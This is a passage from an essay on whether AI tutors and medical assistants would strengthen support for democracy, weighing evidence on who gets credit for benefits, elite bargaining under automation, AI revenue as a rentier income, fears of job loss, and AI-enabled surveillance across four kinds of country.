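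These inputs don't match exactly. The gap comes from surveys in about a hundred countries, and its less educated group ranges from people who never went to school to people who nearly finished. The 30% comes from British graduates and their siblings. Some of the gap probably also reflects the advantage of having more education than other people, which a tutor for everyone could not provide.

The estimate's biggest assumption is that AI would provide the equivalent of a secondary education. In Tennessee, two years of maths practice with an AI tutor available raised scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations a year, far less than the gain from several years of schooling in every subject. The estimate also leaves out health and income, because the studies of those benefits don't provide a comparable figure on support for democracy in principle.

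### Who gets the credit

A teenager in Sierra Leone who learns maths from Gemini could credit Google, her teacher, the education ministry or her own effort. Whom she credits matters because people seem to come to support democracy by living under one that performs well. A benefit can add to that support only if people connect it with how their country is governed. Elected governments built many of the public schools and clinics of the twentieth century and campaigned on them. If a foreign company offers the same chatbot in a democracy and in a neighbouring autocracy, people in both countries learn nothing from it about the merits of elections.

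The experiments on government benefits suggest that AI services might instead change support for incumbents, which would not show that people had come to prefer democracy. A government that provides AI services under its own name could gain support for its incumbents, as Uruguay's did with its cash payments. If a company or charity provides the service, incumbents might lose votes, as sitting mayors in Brazil did when water tanks came from outside the government.

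Early survey data suggest that people think of AI mainly as a product of science. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer overall and among the leading predictors in every country. When the researchers sorted people into eleven groups by other values and social position, the favourable share varied only from 49% to 62%. The survey had no question about who deserves credit for AI's benefits, so this evidence is indirect.

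Flanders and Nungsari also suggest that people may view AI favourably either because they trust their institutions to manage it well or because they distrust those institutions so much that they see a machine as a cleaner alternative to a corrupt official. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the second would weaken the optimists' case, because good experiences with AI could then make some people keener to hand decisions to a system that nobody elected.

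### What made people hard to ignore

Development also gave ordinary people bargaining power, regardless of whether it changed their preferences. Factories needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, and armies needed soldiers, all of whom could refuse to cooperate.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known theory of democracy on this kind of pressure. In their account, an elite facing angry crowds can promise lower taxes or cheaper bread, but the crowds know it may break the promise once they go home. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it lets people enforce it later. Industrialization makes extending the vote less frightening to the elite, because a factory, unlike a great estate, is worth little if voters divide it up, and its owner gains from the schools they demand. It also makes refusing the vote more dangerous, because workers gather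 in cities and a strike can stop production far beyond one plant.

In simplified form, the elite concedes democracy when

d < r and d < q,

where d is what it expects to lose under democracy, r is the cost of holding people down by force, and q is the expected cost of doing neither and risking a revolt. With invented numbers, an industrial elite might face d = 20, r = 30 and q = 40, so it concedes. Now suppose machines do most of the work. People who live on government payments may vote for much larger ones, which raises d to 50. Automated policing cuts r to 10, and with no strikes to fear, q falls to 5. The elite's cheapest choice is now to do nothing. A stronger wish for democracy enters this calculation only through q, by making a revolt more likely. If a revolt has little chance of succeeding, a change in attitudes makes little difference.

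Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, starts from a similar bargain, in which democracy lasts as long as the people who lose an election would rather accept the result than fight to overturn it. Inequality makes losing more costly for the rich, because poorer voters will want to tax them more. Growth makes it less costly because, as Lipset argued, the rich hardly miss the money. Owners of wealth also have less to fear from voters if they can move it abroad.

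AI affects these conditions in different directions. Boix considers one future in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, and another in which it replaces all labour. In both, incomes rise in rich countries and wealth becomes easier to move, which should help democracy, but the gap between owners and everyone else widens, which should harm it. Poorer countries may get only the harm, because many hoped to develop by attracting factories with cheap labour. A factory run by robots can be anywhere, and companies may prefer to put it near their customers in rich countries. Boix therefore expects AI to make existing democracies in the developing world more fragile and new ones less likely.

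This is a serious reason to doubt that AI will do for poor countries what industry did for South Korea. A country could gain better medicine and teaching while losing the jobs that would have brought people together in factories and offices.

### AI revenue as a rent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve people's interests largely because they depend on those people, and that elections are only the most visible part of this dependence. On its account, if AI systems produce most of the income, a government no longer needs productive citizens to fund it. If machines do the policing and fighting, rulers no longer depend on soldiers' obedience, a worry Amodei shares. If AI drafts and interprets laws, the laws may become too complicated for ordinary people to use against the state. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel argues that democracy arose under unusual conditions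 that may not last.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power. A state that earns its money from AI loses the first reason, just as an oil-funded rentier state does. Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace the people who run the government and the army.

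They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a similar share of a government's revenue, that would be a sign that the government needed its people less.

Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine illustrate this with a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.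 Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share such wealth when they feel threatened, and Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the south of the country until the mid-1970s.

Oman is the more troubling case for optimists because its people live much longer than they did in 1971 but still can't vote their ruler out. If such rulers share because they fear revolt, automated policing could also remove their reason to share. Paglayan found that civil wars frightened elites into paying for mass schooling, so an elite with nothing to fear might not educate the poor at all, even to make them obedient.

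Workers have also helped to pay for new machines through their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which this stops mattering. It defines a surplus,

B(x) = S(x) − T(x),

where x is how far automation has advanced, S is the saving that comes from capital and artificial labour, and T is what it costs to maintain the automated system and keep extending it. Once B is positive, automation can pay for its own expansion without any saving from wages. Who benefits then depends on who owns the system. This is a theoretical model, and it doesn't predict when, or whether, an economy will reach that point.

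### Replies to the automation argument

The most direct reply is that people who can still vote don't need to be economically useful to have political influence. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Boix similarly argues that if AI harms many voters, parties that want to win elections have to offer retraining, regulation or redistribution, which can restore people's willingness to accept the system.

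Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in rich countries is unlikely, partly because none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. That record is less reassuring now that the V-Dem Institute has reclassified Hungary, where income is well above that level, as an autocracy. The correction Boix describes also requires politicians to answer to voters rather than donors. In US federal elections, the richest 0.01% of households gave 40% of all campaign contributions in 2012, up from 10–15% before the early 1990s. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI's demand for computing has concentrated capital further and given technology companies more reason to influence their regulators.

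Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because most voters have parents who are pensioners or expect to become pensioners themselves, and because working people pay for the pensions. No country has yet tested what happens to elections when most adults depend on income that a few companies produce.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that the country remains a democracy despite its resource wealth, and invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so it shows that democratic institutions can survive oil income, not that oil income creates them. That fits Haber and Menaldo's doubts about whether oil makes countries autocratic, and it suggests that existing democracies have the most control over how AI revenue affects them.

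The same paper questions whether workers will lose out at all. Wages can rise even as labour's share of a country's income falls. For example, if AI raises output from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their earnings rise from 60 to 75. The paper's estimates suggest that a technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages in all twelve industrialized economies studied. Governments would then still have plenty of wages to tax. But the result assumes competitive markets and is more relevant to an economy where most people still work than to one where machines have replaced them.

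*Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI systems process, and argues that they should do this before they lose any reason to share the money. It overstates the danger by saying that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A state that relied on this tax would also have the kind of income that is supposed to create the danger. Giving people a stake of their own would partly avoid this problem. Boix suggests granting everyone some capital at birth and letting them spend only the returns, and Drago and Laine want AI that makes individual workers more productive and stays under their control.

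### Losing work, or expecting to

In the past, incomes usually rose through people's own work, while AI could bring benefits and take away work at the same time. Job losses might easily cancel out the gain in support for democracy estimated above. If losing a job to AI lowered a person's support by 0.2 SD (an invented figure), job losses among 15% of the population would cancel out an average gain of 0.03 SD.

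Researchers have begun to test whether expecting job losses from AI affects political attitudes. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries for *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy, even after adjusting for their politics, background and views of technology. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that the survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and that the average answer was 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, respondents leaned only slightly towards the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

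To look for cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States, described in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Some participants saw a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others saw one in which it creates new jobs. The first group reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI.

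The experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the gloomy one lowering trust and how much from the hopeful one raising it. Participants had also just read the scenario, and the effect may not last. Most importantly, the experiments measured trust rather than support for democracy.

Money might not make up for losing a job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits, while a third mainly valued the work itself, 23% the company of other people and 17% the status. One worker in five said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and this share was about the same among people with low and high incomes.

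People who worked mainly for money had the most negative view of AI's effect on politics and were the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, those who valued their work for other reasons showed the sharpest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". These people stand to lose much that a basic income would not replace. The pattern is a correlation, and pessimistic people may expect the worst of both AI and politics. An older American study, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, similarly found that workers who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI tended to hold more populist attitudes.

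People are divided over how AI will affect jobs and the economy. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI would do broad economic harm, for example by replacing workers and lowering wages. Another 33.5% thought it would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers in at least some ways. The rest doubted it would have much effect or were very unsure. The pessimists favoured taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration. Elected governments can adopt such policies, so pessimism about AI can lead people to make demands through democracy as well as to turn against it.

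Exposure to earlier automation was often associated with support for the populist right, but so far exposure to AI hasn't followed that pattern. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that western Europeans in jobs more exposed to AI are more likely to support the mainstream right and less likely to support the left or the populist right. Its explanation is that many of these workers expect AI to raise their pay. They might well change their minds if AI began to replace them.

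In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether politicians could mobilize people over AI by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Others read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't produce a comparable increase in willingness to sign a petition on the subject. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about 3 points.

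Only about 3% of the sample signed. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians who avoid the subject leave voters unrepresented, which could discourage them from taking part in politics. The researchers interviewed people two years ago, when many had little experience of AI, so a politician with a vivid local example of job losses might now get a stronger response.

### Watching citizens and serving them

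AI can also change how easily a government can suppress opposition. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Governments bought more of it after unrest in their area. Conditions that usually encourage protest, such as good weather, then led to less unrest where governments had bought more. The companies that won these contracts also developed more new products, including commercial ones. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, contrary to the old hope that autocracies would have to allow more freedom to keep innovating.

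In terms of the bargaining model, the cameras lower both the cost of repression and the risk of revolt, without changing anyone's preferences.

Surveillance can also help rulers learn what people think when people give them only safe answers. Boix describes how the Chinese state monitors social media to find out what people are unhappy about and adjusts its policies in response. It can then repair a road that many people complain about while still arresting someone who organizes a march. Such an autocracy could provide better services than its predecessors without holding elections, and the people who benefit might reasonably approve of it.

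The same technology can help citizens. Boix recalls that Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy, called the internet a "liberation technology" in 2010 because people could use it to expose wrongdoing and organize protests. But Boix found little evidence that digital technology had helped opposition movements democratize autocracies. He expects strong democratic institutions to limit abuse of AI, and autocracies to use it to entrench themselves. However, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83% of local elected officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, and 53% expected threats to US democracy. Most also expected AI to worsen people's mental and physical health, the opposite of what Amodei predicts.

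A more promising possibility is that AI helps people deal with the state. An assistant that tells a villager which benefits she is entitled to and fills in the form could make her less dependent on a local politician's favour. The Brazilian tanks reduced this dependence by giving people their own water. Nobody has yet shown that an AI assistant can do the same, and the assistant would fail if officials could ignore a correct application.

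Many supporters of AI in government assume a longer chain of effects. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* finds that much of the research it reviews treats participation as a by-product of automation. In this account, AI makes services more efficient, which improves people's lives, and satisfied people think better of their government and then take part more. The evidence from earlier benefits contradicts the last step at least as often as it supports it. In Kenya and Zimbabwe, education made people more critical of those in power, and in Zimbabwe it also made them take part less.

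Automated services may do political harm even when they work well. In the experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about governments using AI for various tasks. A description that stressed the benefits still lowered their sense of control in every area of government tested. A description that stressed the risks of delegating decisions to AI lowered both their sense of control and their trust in institutions. Amodei's argument assumes that people who feel secure will want more say over their lives. A government that serves them efficiently through a system they can't question may make them feel secure while giving them less say.

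### The same benefits in four countries

Suppose a free AI tutor and an AI medical assistant reach four countries at once, and both work.

In a working democracy, people already have reasons to support the system, and the gains would add to them. The effect would be largest if elected governments visibly chose to provide the services and reached the people whom schools and clinics had served badly. But most people in such a country already finish secondary school and live long lives, so they have less to gain than people elsewhere. Satisfaction with democracy could rise quickly without much change in support for it. The main danger is that people lose work and status at the same time and may then judge the system by what they lost.

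A failing democracy, where elections still matter but the government is corrupt or ineffective, has more room for improvement. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that years of unsuccessful democracy build support, so AI could do a lot to build it by making the government perform better. If AI bypassed the government instead, it might reduce support by showing people that a foreign company teaches their children better than the state does. Much would also depend on whether AI weakened local patrons or gave them another favour to hand out. If the president was also attacking the courts, better-educated citizens might notice sooner and object, as they did in Senegal, but strong party loyalty could still keep the president in office.

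People in a poor autocracy would probably gain the most in health and schooling, and their wish for a say in government might also grow the most. Secondary schooling seems to have raised support for democracy in Zimbabwe under Mugabe. Yet the first political effect might well be to strengthen the ruler, who would take credit for the improvement and could buy cheap surveillance from abroad. Treisman's evidence suggests that the more important effect might come years later, when the ruler died or lost power and the population was healthier and better educated. That delayed effect is the best reason for optimism about such countries, but the evidence for it comes from a period when development also gave people jobs that mattered to the economy. If AI prevented those jobs from appearing, people might want more say under the new ruler but have little power to demand it.

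AI tutors and medical assistants would add little to what people in a rich autocracy already have. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the world in AI use, and there is no sign so far that either government has become easier to remove. Such states can also afford the best surveillance, and they could add income from AI to what they already earn from oil or investments. Their ruling families and parties have managed repeated successions, so even a leader's death may not create an opening for change. A severe economic failure or a split within the ruling group would be more likely than further improvements in hospitals to change how they are governed.
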